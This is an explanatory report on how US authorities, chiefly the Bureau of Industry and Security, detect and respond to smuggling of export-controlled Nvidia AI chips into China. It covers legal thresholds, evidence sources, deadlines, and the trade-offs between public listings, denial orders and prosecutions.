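# Enforcement options after detecting diversion of export-controlled AI chips

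## What is AI chip diversion, and who can act on it?

AI chip diversion is the movement of export-controlled processors to a destination, user or use not allowed by the export rules or the sale's licence. The term mostly refers to Nvidia data-centre chips that reach China through third countries. The United States controls these chips under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern goods with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the EAR under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

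The chip controls date from October 2022, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them a year later. The latest major rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restates the rationale for the controls, which is that large amounts of computing power can train and run AI models that help a foreign military or intelligence service, for example with weapons design, cyber-espionage or disinformation.

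### Which chips and which transfers

The EAR give each type of controlled good a classification number. Number 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090 covers the servers and other computers that contain them. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), roughly the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A data-centre chip falls under 3A090 if its TPP is 4,800 or more, and some slower but densely built chips are covered too. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a standard unit, has a TPP of about 15,800.

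Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the chip's classification, its destination and where the buyer's parent company is based. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that exporters need a licence for countries in BIS's Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, the last of which lists countries under a US arms embargo, including China. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) summarises BIS guidance of 31 May 2026, which confirmed that sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary need a licence wherever the subsidiary operates.

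The list of destinations that require a licence changes often. In July 2026 BIS gave the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there licence-free access to advanced chips (BIS, 2026). On 19 November 2026 it added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Buyers with a US parent company are exempt if BIS receives certain reports. Before 19 November, a sale to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent generally needed no licence, so a seller could lawfully supply the chips if it did not know they would be smuggled onward.

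A sale between two foreign countries can break US law even if no American takes part. The EAR cover exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfers", in which goods change user or use without crossing a border. The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to foreign-made goods, including chips, that depend on American technology. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, but they remain subject to the EAR when an owner in Malaysia sells them to a buyer in Shenzhen. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that the Malaysian owner is then liable.

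Whether a chip can legally be exported to China can depend on where it is shipped from. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS reviews applications to export Nvidia's H200 from the United States to China case by case. The exporter must meet conditions that include independent testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the volume of US sales. Applications to send the same chip to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial, so BIS will normally refuse them.

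### A typical diversion

AI chips can pass through several companies before they reach a smuggler. Server builders such as Dell, Lenovo and Super Micro mount Nvidia's chips in servers. They sell some servers directly and others through a few large distributors, which sell to many small resellers around the world.

A diversion often starts when a front company in Southeast Asia orders servers from one of these resellers. Smugglers set up the company to have an acceptable name on the paperwork. It describes itself as a data-centre operator and signs a statement that it will use the servers at a local address. When the servers arrive, the front company repacks them and a freight forwarder takes them to Hong Kong or mainland China, where a broker delivers them to the buyer. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, collected press interviews with Chinese chip sellers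 for *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Most of the sellers confirmed that they worked with several distributors, used shell companies overseas and relied on simple tricks such as labelling shipments as tea or toys. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s.

The clearest offence in this chain is the unlicensed reexport from Southeast Asia to China. The false end-use statement is also a violation. Whether the reseller committed one depends on what it knew when it made the sale.

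CNAS also describes a larger variant, in which smugglers set up a real cloud company in a third country, buy directly from a server builder or chip maker, and send on only part of the stock. An inspector who visits will find a working data centre. A front company that has no real servers can also try to pass an inspection. Prosecutors in the 2026 Super Micro case allege that the defendants put out non-working replica servers with copied serial-number stickers.

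### Access that is not diversion

Chinese companies also obtain restricted computing power lawfully, partly by buying chips under licence. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. It then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. By then, Beijing had restricted imports, and about 600,000 H200s were reportedly sitting in Hong Kong.

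Instead of smuggling chips, a Chinese company can rent them in a data centre in Malaysia or Japan and use them over the internet, so the chips never move. BIS issued an advisory opinion in 2009 that providing computing capacity in this way was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Renting abroad was therefore an open alternative to smuggling for most of the time the chip controls have existed.

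The November 2026 rule makes some rental of computing power a licensing violation, although smaller-scale rental remains lawful. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP in total (about 760 H100s) to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another D:5 country. The requirement also applies to a data centre that takes on such customers after it has received the chips, and operators who already serve them have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, is exempt. The legal status of earlier rental arrangements is less clear, and Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about it "contestable".

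Finding Chinese customers on a firm's books does not establish diversion, because renting servers to Chinese companies is not in itself diversion. Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean firm with close ties to China, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent out to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). It is also suspected of smuggling chips into China, which would be diversion.

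### What BIS can do alone

BIS can take several actions without a prosecutor. It can impose a new licence requirement by rule, and the Export Control Reform Act lets it do so without advance notice or public comment. After consulting other departments, it can refuse a licence or attach conditions. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which notifies the company that a particular export now needs a licence. BIS chairs the interagency committee that adds foreign companies to the Entity List, the public list of parties to whom exports of specified items need a licence.

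BIS can issue a temporary denial order against a company or person it suspects. The order usually bars the target from every transaction that involves goods under the EAR. According to BIS's *Penalties* page, officials issue these orders without hearing the other side, for up to 180 days, and can renew them. BIS can also impose fines and longer denials of export privileges through its own administrative process. It can use these powers against foreign companies. A fine may be hard to collect from a firm with no assets in the United States, but a denial order also makes it unlawful for anyone else to take part in an export transaction with that firm, so it hurts any business that needs American technology.

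BIS has its own investigators and field offices, and it takes confidential reports of violations. The Justice Department brings criminal charges and seeks the extradition of suspects abroad. Two other federal agencies often share the investigative work. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) leads on counterintelligence, which matters when a foreign state may be behind the purchase. Homeland Security Investigations, part of the Department of Homeland Security, specialises in smuggling across the US border and works closely with the customs officers who can hold and seize cargo.

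Once the chips are in another country, US agents cannot search a warehouse or arrest anyone there on their own authority. Avellar and Grunewald judge that tracing chips through foreign companies may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, because it requires access to company records and sometimes site visits. A foreign government may also prefer to apply its own law. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 in a case about servers worth $390 million. By Grunewald's account, the Commerce Department had begun investigating Megaspeed when Singapore detained one of the company's executives, and the Justice Department later took over the investigation.

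### Knowledge, wilfulness and penalties

The civil maximum is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The dollar figure dates from January 2025 and normally rises with inflation, but Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* reports that the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 adjustment for all federal civil penalties. The criminal maximum is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation. In a large chip deal, the civil fine can be much larger than the criminal fine, and for the $120 million order above it could reach $240 million. Criminal charges add the threat of prison, which gives prosecutors leverage to make a defendant cooperate.

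These penalties require different states of mind. BIS can impose a civil penalty for an unlicensed export or reexport without showing that the exporter knew a licence was necessary, a standard known as strict liability.

"Knowledge" matters for suppliers further up the chain, and for rules that depend on how the buyer will use the goods. The EAR define it as positive knowledge of a fact or awareness of a high probability that the fact exists or will come about. BIS can infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning them. Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does with their products unless they know, in this sense, that it intends to divert them. BIS guidance adds a duty to inquire when a transaction shows "red flags", and forbids companies to "self-blind" by avoiding relevant information. A very large order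 from a new data-centre company with no website would be an obvious red flag.

Under the U.S. Code, criminal penalties apply only to those who "willfully" commit, attempt or conspire to commit a violation, or aid and abet one. Courts generally take this to mean that the person knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation it broke. A careless exporter may therefore owe a civil fine without having committed a crime. False labels and sham companies are useful to prosecutors as evidence of that knowledge, because people rarely use them for sales they believe to be legal.

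BIS has made little use of the middle category. In *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that BIS had not adequately charged companies with "knowing" violations and had not imposed significant fines. Penalties have since gone up, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, while government training and outreach for exporters have slowed. Kennedy and Kim's Senate bill, the *ECRA Penalty Increase Act*, would raise the statute's fixed maximum civil penalty from $300,000 to $1.2 million, before inflation adjustments.

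### How much gets through

Nobody has a direct count of smuggled chips. The most detailed public estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. It adds up the diverted or missing chips in indictments and investigative reporting, which come to the equivalent of nearly 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Allowing for undetected smuggling, it estimates a total of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents, with 90% confidence. The median of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The low end of the range is close to the documented total, so most of the uncertainty is about how much smuggling went undetected.

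An earlier CNAS estimate for 2024 alone had a median of 140,000 chips and a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS simulated the two smuggling routes described above, using press reports to guess the number of front companies and the size of their orders.

Customs records provide a separate check on the smuggling estimates. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. This gap supports the estimates but doesn't prove them, because two countries' trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as goods travelling through a third port.

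The newest figure is higher. In *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* equates this to as many as 1.5 million chips. The gigawatt figure does not convert neatly into Epoch AI's unit, because newer chips do more computing per watt. But on either estimate, the trade is too large for a handful of prosecutions to account for.

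BIS has a small budget for dealing with this. Its total budget was $191 million in 2025, and CNAS estimated that about $55 million a year went to export enforcement. Smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from just three of the cases reported in the press. The Senate investigators found that BIS could not afford enough end-use checks, the visits that confirm whether goods are where the exporter said they would be, and that its core computer systems dated from 2006. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald expect that this would still not be enough.

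## What does a detection prove, and how soon must the agency act?

A full diversion case establishes that controlled chips left their approved location, where they went, who received them and what the people involved knew. A single detection rarely establishes more than one or two of these. BIS then has to decide whether it knows enough to act or has time to gather more evidence.

### How diversion comes to light

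Employees, competitors and suppliers sometimes report a suspicious order to BIS. An employee's tip can reveal what managers knew, which shipping records seldom do, because the employee may have heard their conversations or kept their messages. Tips can also be mistaken or self-serving, for example when a distributor wants to hurt a rival. BIS can open an investigation on a tip alone, but a court will normally need the informant's testimony or supporting documents. If BIS shows the tip to the suspected company, managers may work out who sent it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce international AI agreements, notes that smaller data centres employ fewer people and so leave fewer traces.

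Customs data can reveal inconsistencies in a shipment's paperwork. US exporters file the details electronically before the goods leave, and BIS can compare the filing with the licence, the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving report. A discrepancy can be good evidence of a false declaration, and courts routinely accept such business records. Matching paperwork proves little, because smugglers can forge it. Avellar and Grunewald expect document checks to work only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication. US filings also don't cover servers shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia. National trade statistics cover more routes, but a gap like the one between the Malaysian and Chinese figures cannot identify a company or a chip. The government keeps individual export filings confidential, which limits what BIS can show to other companies.

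A failed end-use check usually shows that chips are missing, but not where they went. The inspector compares serial numbers in the data centre with BIS's records. Those records, which come from licence applications and export filings, show how many chips a company has received over time, not how many it should have now, and the EAR do not require most buyers to keep inventory logs. The owner may therefore say that it lawfully resold or scrapped some chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study that helps test the claim that chips were scrapped. It found that the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, in Illinois, replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips a year. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would lose about 45 a year, so its owner could not plausibly blame breakdowns for 1,000 missing chips.

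A passed check can mislead more than a failed one. In the Super Micro case, besides the replica servers, prosecutors allege that one defendant posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to verify the identity of the people they meet and check that the equipment runs. Inspectors can also identify a powered-on chip by its built-in cryptographic key, which is harder to fake than a serial-number sticker. Live video inspections are cheaper than visits, but a company can stage them or replace the camera feed with AI-generated video.

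Inspectors also see only the sites they know about. The International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on facility inspections in the 1980s and missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. When a chip inspection finds something, the inspector can testify in court and show photographs to a foreign government, but by then the company knows that BIS is interested in it.

Avellar and Grunewald propose another test that needs no visit. BIS would pick chips by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy or consulate. A missed deadline would give BIS a dated record of noncompliance that it could show to anyone, though it would not prove smuggling. BIS would first need a registry of who owns which chips. Outside researchers can supply only part of that information. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2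 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and hundreds of thousands to millions of the rest have no known owner.

A location signal can establish roughly where a particular chip is. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with its cryptographic key, and the server times the round trip. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds means the chip is at most 100*t* km away. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is within 500 km and cannot be in China. A slow reply proves much less, because congestion or a roundabout route also causes delay. To place a chip in Shenzhen, BIS would need a fast reply to a nearby server, such as one in Hong Kong.

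Smugglers can slow the replies to hide a chip's location. If the estimate assumes ordinary internet delays, they can also use a fast private line to make the chip appear closer than it is. The method does not work while chips are in a crate or a warehouse, and it does not show what the seller knew. To connect a chip to its buyer, BIS would again need a registry, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends alongside the timing checks.

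Developers have tested a basic location check on H100s, and Nvidia is building its own, optional for customers, for its newer Blackwell chips. The Chip Security Act would make such checks compulsory for exported AI chips. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. By July it was one of three chip bills tied to the House defence bill, all facing significant opposition in the tech industry, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026).

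Satellite images are less useful for most smuggling cases. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, they reliably reveal data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for around 10,000 H100s. The reported $120 million order for 2,400 H100s would fall well below that threshold, and an image of a building does not show whose chips are inside.

Reporters can obtain admissions that officials would struggle to get, because a chip seller may speak more freely to the press. The seller may also exaggerate to attract customers. A court will not normally accept an anonymous quotation as proof, and journalists usually refuse to name their sources, so investigators have to establish the same facts independently. Once an article is published, BIS can ask a company or a foreign government about it without revealing anything else it knows, but the article can also alert the smugglers.

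A teardown, in which engineers take a product apart, can reveal a component that its maker should not have been able to buy. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights opened an AI processor from Huawei, which is on the Entity List, and found a chip made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Other engineers can repeat the test on another copy of the product, so the evidence is easy to share with companies and governments. A teardown shows who ended up with the component but not how they got it. The chip reportedly matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, which denied doing business with Huawei. Teardowns are little help in finding smuggled Nvidia servers, because buyers keep them in their own data centres instead of reselling them inside a product.

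An intelligence report may contain the only direct evidence of who ordered the chips and whether they knew the purchase was illegal, for example if an agency intercepted the buyer's messages. But analysts often express their findings as probabilities, and the people they listen to may be lying or badly informed. Special rules govern classified evidence at trial, and the agency that collected the information may refuse to let BIS show it to anyone because disclosure could expose its methods. Investigators then have to look for the same facts in bank records or company emails.

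### What each response requires

The more severe the response, the more officials generally have to establish.

| Response | What officials must establish | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Private warning | No fixed standard | BIS |
| "Is informed" letter | An unacceptable risk of a forbidden use or of diversion to one | BIS |
| Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that the company is involved in activity against US security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of it | Interagency committee |
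| Temporary denial order | An imminent violation, either in time or in likelihood | BIS |
| Civil penalty | A violation that more likely than not took place | Administrative law judge, unless the company settles |
| Conviction | Every element of the crime, including wilfulness, beyond reasonable doubt | Jury, unless the defendant pleads guilty |

A failed end-use check may be enough to justify a private warning. It can also put a company on the Unverified List, which covers foreign firms whose legitimacy BIS cannot confirm. To add a company to the Entity List, BIS and the other agencies need some reason to connect it with harmful activity, but they do not have to prove a particular illegal shipment and can rely on classified information.

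A civil case over an unlicensed reexport depends on the item, the destination and the person who sent it. When BIS pursues a supplier further up the chain, it must also show knowledge, and it has begun to use the full breadth of that term. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty to a criminal charge and settle with BIS over exports to China, at a total cost of $140 million. *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (Carlson, 2025) explains that the BIS settlement relied not just on what the company actually knew but on what it had "reason to know", including its awareness of a high probability. On this reading, which the settlement did not put before a judge, emails in which staff discuss an obvious red flag could support a civil penalty even if nobody wrote that the goods were going to a forbidden buyer.

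Foreign governments have their own evidence thresholds. Police in Singapore or Malaysia will usually want evidence of an offence under local law, such as fraud against the server supplier, before they search a warehouse, and a breach of the EAR may not be enough.

### How long the agency can wait

The agency's shortest deadline is usually the next shipment, because US officials are unlikely to recover chips once they are in mainland China. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through the end of 2025 averages about 17,000 H100 equivalents a month since the controls began. A single network moves only part of that, but thousands of chips may still reach China while BIS waits for better evidence. Location checks cannot help while chips are in transit, so officials may have to decide based on paperwork or a tip.

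Evidence can disappear just as fast. The EAR require companies to keep export records for five years, but a front company set up for smuggling has little reason to comply. Its owners can delete messages and close the business within days of an inspection, a letter or a newspaper article. To reduce this risk, investigators can act under US law before they do anything visible. They can require an American email or cloud provider to preserve a customer's data for 90 days, and renew the request once, without telling the customer. These requests do not help with messages on Chinese services.

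The chips wear out slowly. At the replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, about 98% would still be running after five years. They lose value mainly because newer chips do more work for the same electricity. BIS therefore has to act within the first few years if it wants to deny a buyer computing power, but a prosecution can still deter other smugglers after the chips are obsolete. A rule change can also weaken a case politically. The looser licensing policy for the H200 does not excuse an earlier unlicensed sale, but a defence lawyer might use it to argue for a lighter sentence.

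The last deadline is the limitation period, which gives the government five years to bring a civil or criminal case for an export violation, according to *Mackenzie, Castro Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (2026), from the office of Congressman Ryan Mackenzie. In 2024 Congress doubled the period for sanctions offences to ten years but left export offences at five, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trade Sanction Statute of Limitations Doubled* (2024). Prosecutors may therefore have more time if a smuggler also dealt with a sanctioned person or bank.

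Mackenzie's bill would extend the period for export violations to ten years. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 44–0 on 22 April 2026, according to CongressDocket's *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2026). In June, Mackenzie filed the same text as a proposed amendment with the House Rules Committee (2026). Senators Husted and Warner introduced the U.S. Senate's *To provide for a ten-year statute of limitations for export control violations* (2026) on 7 August, so Congress had not changed the period by then. Under the Senate bill, BIS could meet the civil deadline by issuing a charging letter, the document that opens its administrative case.

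The difference will soon matter for the earliest chip diversions, whose time limits will start to run out in October 2027. Congress can extend a time limit that is still running, but the Supreme Court held in *Stogner v. California* (2003) that a legislature cannot revive a criminal case after the limit has expired. Prosecutors who are short of time can ask a grand jury for a sealed indictment, which generally meets the deadline while keeping the charges secret until an arrest.

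### Intelligence analysts inside BIS

BIS already receives intelligence, and its Information Triage Unit reviews reports on foreign buyers. *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence* (Chung, 2025) describes current intelligence sharing as a series of one-off emails, briefing books and calls, often after a violation. Chung, a former US intelligence officer, proposes placing about ten specialists with BIS's enforcement staff. They would come from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. The team would continuously map smuggling routes and shell companies, and could use the Treasury's records of suspicious payments. Chung argues that the agencies could set this up by written agreement, without a new law or budget.

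The analysts would probably help most with warnings and listings, because BIS can use secret information for these without presenting it in court. Chung suggests the team could also remove sensitive details from its findings and share the rest, such as the naming patterns of shell companies, with companies and allies. Some foreign governments that fear a political or economic backlash may cooperate more readily through intelligence channels than in public.

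Several legal limits make the arrangement harder than an exchange of staff. The CIA has no police, subpoena or law-enforcement powers, and the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes a provision that states the same limit for the Director of National Intelligence. BIS agents would have to carry out the interviews and searches themselves. US law lets intelligence agencies collect information abroad about foreigners at a law-enforcement agency's request, but this authority does not cover US citizens or companies, so it is more useful against a broker in Shenzhen than against an American supplier. If the analysts work closely on a criminal case, prosecutors may also have to search intelligence files for material that could help the defence.

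Another problem, according to Chung, is the long-standing ban on corporate espionage to benefit American companies. Tracking smuggled Nvidia chips seems clearly different from stealing a competitor's designs, but an investigation into Chinese chip buyers could also turn up commercial secrets. Uncertainty about what the ban covers makes intelligence agencies cautious, and Chung wants clearer guidance for them.

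Companies may also stop volunteering information if they think spies will read it. Chung would keep their compliance reports separate from intelligence work and have independent inspectors check for misuse. But Chung does not fully address a drawback of strict separation, which would keep some of the best information about suspicious orders from the analysts who are supposed to connect it with other evidence.

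A ten-person trial would be cheap and could produce leads that BIS cannot generate alone. Chung accepts that it would not solve the problem of scale. BIS would still need secure offices, computers, and its own staff to follow up the leads. *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) puts the agency's 2026 budget at $235 million for all its work.

### Questions before choosing a response

An official who has just learned of a possible diversion needs to answer these questions:

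- Did the transaction break the rules in force on the day it took place?
- Where are the chips now, and which government could hold them?
- Is another shipment on its way, and how many chips would get through if BIS waited a month?
- Which fact is still missing? If it is the buyer's name, shipping or bank records may supply it. If it is what the seller knew, BIS probably needs internal messages or a witness.
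- Can BIS show its evidence to the company, a foreign government or a court without exposing an informant or an intelligence method?
- Do the smugglers already know that someone has noticed? After a failed inspection or a newspaper article, secrecy has less value and the evidence is at greater risk.
- When did the oldest violation take place, and how much of the five years remains?
- Is the aim to stop the chips, punish the people responsible or learn who else is involved?

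## What does making a diversion public gain, and what does it give away?

Public disclosure warns every exporter at once, but also the smugglers. BIS can disclose a diversion through the Entity List, the Unverified List, a temporary denial order, a charging letter or an official statement. Prosecutors can also unseal criminal charges. These instruments differ in how fast officials can use them and how much evidence they reveal.

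### How each public instrument works

To put a company on the Entity List, an agency sends a proposal to the End-User Review Committee. The Commerce Department chairs the committee, and the State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury departments also vote. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* requires members to vote within 30 days unless they all agree to wait. A majority can add a company, but removal takes a unanimous vote. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to two higher committees and then to the President. BIS then publishes the company's name in the Federal Register, usually with only a short reason. The committee can choose a private letter instead of a public listing.

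Listings used to apply only to the companies they named. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed parties, according to BIS's *News and Updates*.

BIS alone decides who goes on the Unverified List. Under eCFR's *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)*, it can add a foreign company when it cannot complete an end-use check for reasons outside the US government's control. The company may be unable to show where the goods went, inspectors may be unable to find the company, or the host government may block the visit. The timetable in FinIntegrity's *Unverified and Unsure* (2024) is slow compared with how quickly a front company can ship its stock. BIS can list a company 60 days after requesting a check, and if it still has no result after another 60 days, it starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List.

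Before any sale that does not need a licence, a supplier must get a signed statement from a buyer on the Unverified List. The buyer names the end user, promises not to divert the goods and agrees to end-use checks on its transactions of the past five years. The statement adds little for AI chips in countries such as Malaysia, where most buyers have needed a licence since 19 November 2026. But the list gives honest companies a reason to cooperate, because BIS removes them once they pass a check. BIS removed nine Chinese parties in this way (BIS, 2022).

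The temporary denial order is the fastest binding measure. BIS staff apply to the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, who can issue it without a hearing. eCFR's *Temporary denials* requires the order to describe the imminent violation, but in wording consistent with "investigative concerns". BIS can therefore name a company without revealing how it found out. BIS does not need to know when the next shipment will leave, because evidence of deliberate or covert past violations can show that more are likely.

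The company can appeal to an administrative law judge, who has 10 working days to make a recommendation. The Under Secretary then has five working days to decide, and the order stays in force throughout. If the violations keep recurring, BIS can renew the order for up to a year at a time.

BIS used to keep charging letters confidential until the administrative case ended. Matthew Axelrod, then head of BIS enforcement, objected that other companies doing the same thing as those charged "aren't fully disincentivized to stop" (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Higher Penalties, Other Measures to Incentivize Export Compliance Under Consideration*). Since June 2022, BIS has published the letters when it files them. The first accused the Russian oligarch Roman Abramovich of illegally exporting two aircraft (BIS, *Bureau of Industry and Security Announces Changes to Administrative Enforcement Program*,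 2022). On the same day, the Justice Department obtained warrants to seize both planes.

BIS can still send a private draft first and negotiate. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, settled at that stage over goods it shipped in 2021 and 2022. BIS did not announce the penalty until February 2026, so other exporters waited years for the official account of what had gone wrong.

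To bring criminal charges, prosecutors either present evidence to a grand jury or ask a judge to approve a complaint based on an agent's sworn statement. They often keep the charges sealed until an arrest, so when the charges become public can depend on when a suspect travels. Charging documents usually reveal the most. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* summarises the August 2025 complaint against two people who ran ALX Solutions, a Californian company. They allegedly described controlled chips as low-technology goods and named freight forwarders as the final customers. Payments came from companies in China and Hong Kong that did not appear on the shipping papers, and ALX failed an end-use check in Singapore.

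BIS can issue an official statement the day it learns something, without naming anyone. In June 2022, BIS and the Treasury's financial-crime bureau told banks how to spot Russian evasion of export controls. They also gave banks a code to put on reports of suspicious payments so that investigators could find them quickly.

BIS has also published a list of goods instead of companies. After Russia invaded Ukraine, BIS named individual aircraft that it believed had violated the controls. General Prohibition 10 bars anyone from financing, storing, moving or servicing an item they know was exported illegally, and the list gave mechanics and parts dealers that knowledge. BIS could in principle publish the serial numbers of diverted servers too. That would probably achieve less, because a server can run for years in Shenzhen without outside help, unlike an airliner, which has to land at foreign airports.

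A BIS listing alone does not bar a bank from serving a company. Paul, Weiss' *Commerce's BIS Issues Guidance to Financial Institutions on Export Control Compliance* explains that BIS wants banks to find out whether a listed customer trades in controlled goods and, if so, to ask it to certify that it has proper safeguards. BIS accepts that banks will review most payments afterwards, but it recommends checking names before payment for parties under a denial order and for some on the Entity List. Foreign banks can also violate export controls if they knowingly finance an illegal shipment.

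| Instrument | What changes for suppliers | What changes for banks | What the named party can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | They need a licence, which BIS usually refuses | Closer checks on the customer | Ask the committee for removal |
| Unverified List | They need a signed statement for licence-free sales | Closer checks on the customer | Pass an end-use check |
| Temporary denial order | They must stop dealing with the party in goods under the EAR | They should hold matching payments | Appeal, or oppose renewal |
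| Charging letter | No new ban, but a clear warning sign | A reason to review past payments | Contest the case or settle |
| Unsealed charges | No new ban, but ignorance is hard to claim | A reason to review past payments | Stand trial, plead guilty or avoid arrest |
| Official statement | They may have to investigate the signs it describes | They can search for the same signs | No formal procedure |

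### Warnings, liability and allies

A public listing can reach a server builder in Texas, a reseller in Malaysia and a freight forwarder in Hong Kong on the same day, while a private letter reaches only its recipient. Many exporters use software that checks customers against US lists. A listing also makes a later case simpler, because BIS does not have to uncover a hidden military use if the customer's name was already on the list.

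Applied Materials sent about $126 million of equipment through its Korean subsidiary, without a licence, to a Chinese customer that had been added to the list in 2020. It paid a $252 million penalty, the legal maximum. In June 2026 the German manufacturer Bosch, which had reported itself and cooperated, agreed to a $36 million penalty for sending $72 million of sensors and software to Huawei and its affiliates. The two cases also reveal a weakness, because large companies with compliance departments kept supplying listed customers, in Bosch's case for four years.

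There is good evidence that public restrictions change the behaviour of legitimate American companies, perhaps more than BIS intends. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, found that American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under US export controls became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including those the controls did not target. The affected suppliers lost about $130 billion in stock-market value. The study does not cover smugglers, who are not publicly traded and are already avoiding the rules.

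Foreign governments can copy a public list or use it to justify an investigation. Taiwan added Huawei to its export-control list in June 2025, some months after the TechInsights teardown of a Huawei processor. The United States had listed Huawei six years earlier, so allies do not always follow quickly. Members of Congress can use public cases to argue for chip tracking or a larger BIS budget. If BIS keeps its cases secret, Congress has to rely on journalists and private researchers.

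### Deterrence: certainty and severity

In the standard model of deterrence, which the economist Gary Becker set out in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), a would-be offender compares the profit from a crime with the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Suppose a seller would earn 20%, or $24 million, on the $120 million server order described earlier. The maximum civil fine is $240 million, so the sale would lose money on average only if the chance of paying that fine were greater than one in ten.

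In this calculation, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of being caught, but real offenders seem to respond more to the chance of being caught. Daniel Nagin's review of the evidence, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), found that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Most of that evidence comes from ordinary crime, but there is good reason to expect the same of chip smuggling. A front company with no assets will never pay a $240 million fine, and an organiser who stays in China is unlikely to go to prison. They can expect to lose only a shipment and a supplier. BIS makes those losses more likely by checking more shipments, and a higher maximum penalty does not help. Severity matters more to a company like Applied Materials, which has property, employees and customers in the United States.

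Publicity matters for deterrence because an arrest that nobody hears of prevents that suspect's next shipment but deters no one else. However, a public case can also suggest that the risk is low if smugglers compare it with the size of the trade. Epoch AI's total of documented diversions, which includes chips known only from press reports, is less than half its median estimate of all smuggling. Nobody has shown how many would-be smugglers the cases of 2025 and 2026 deterred. The trade remained large, but it might have been larger without those cases.

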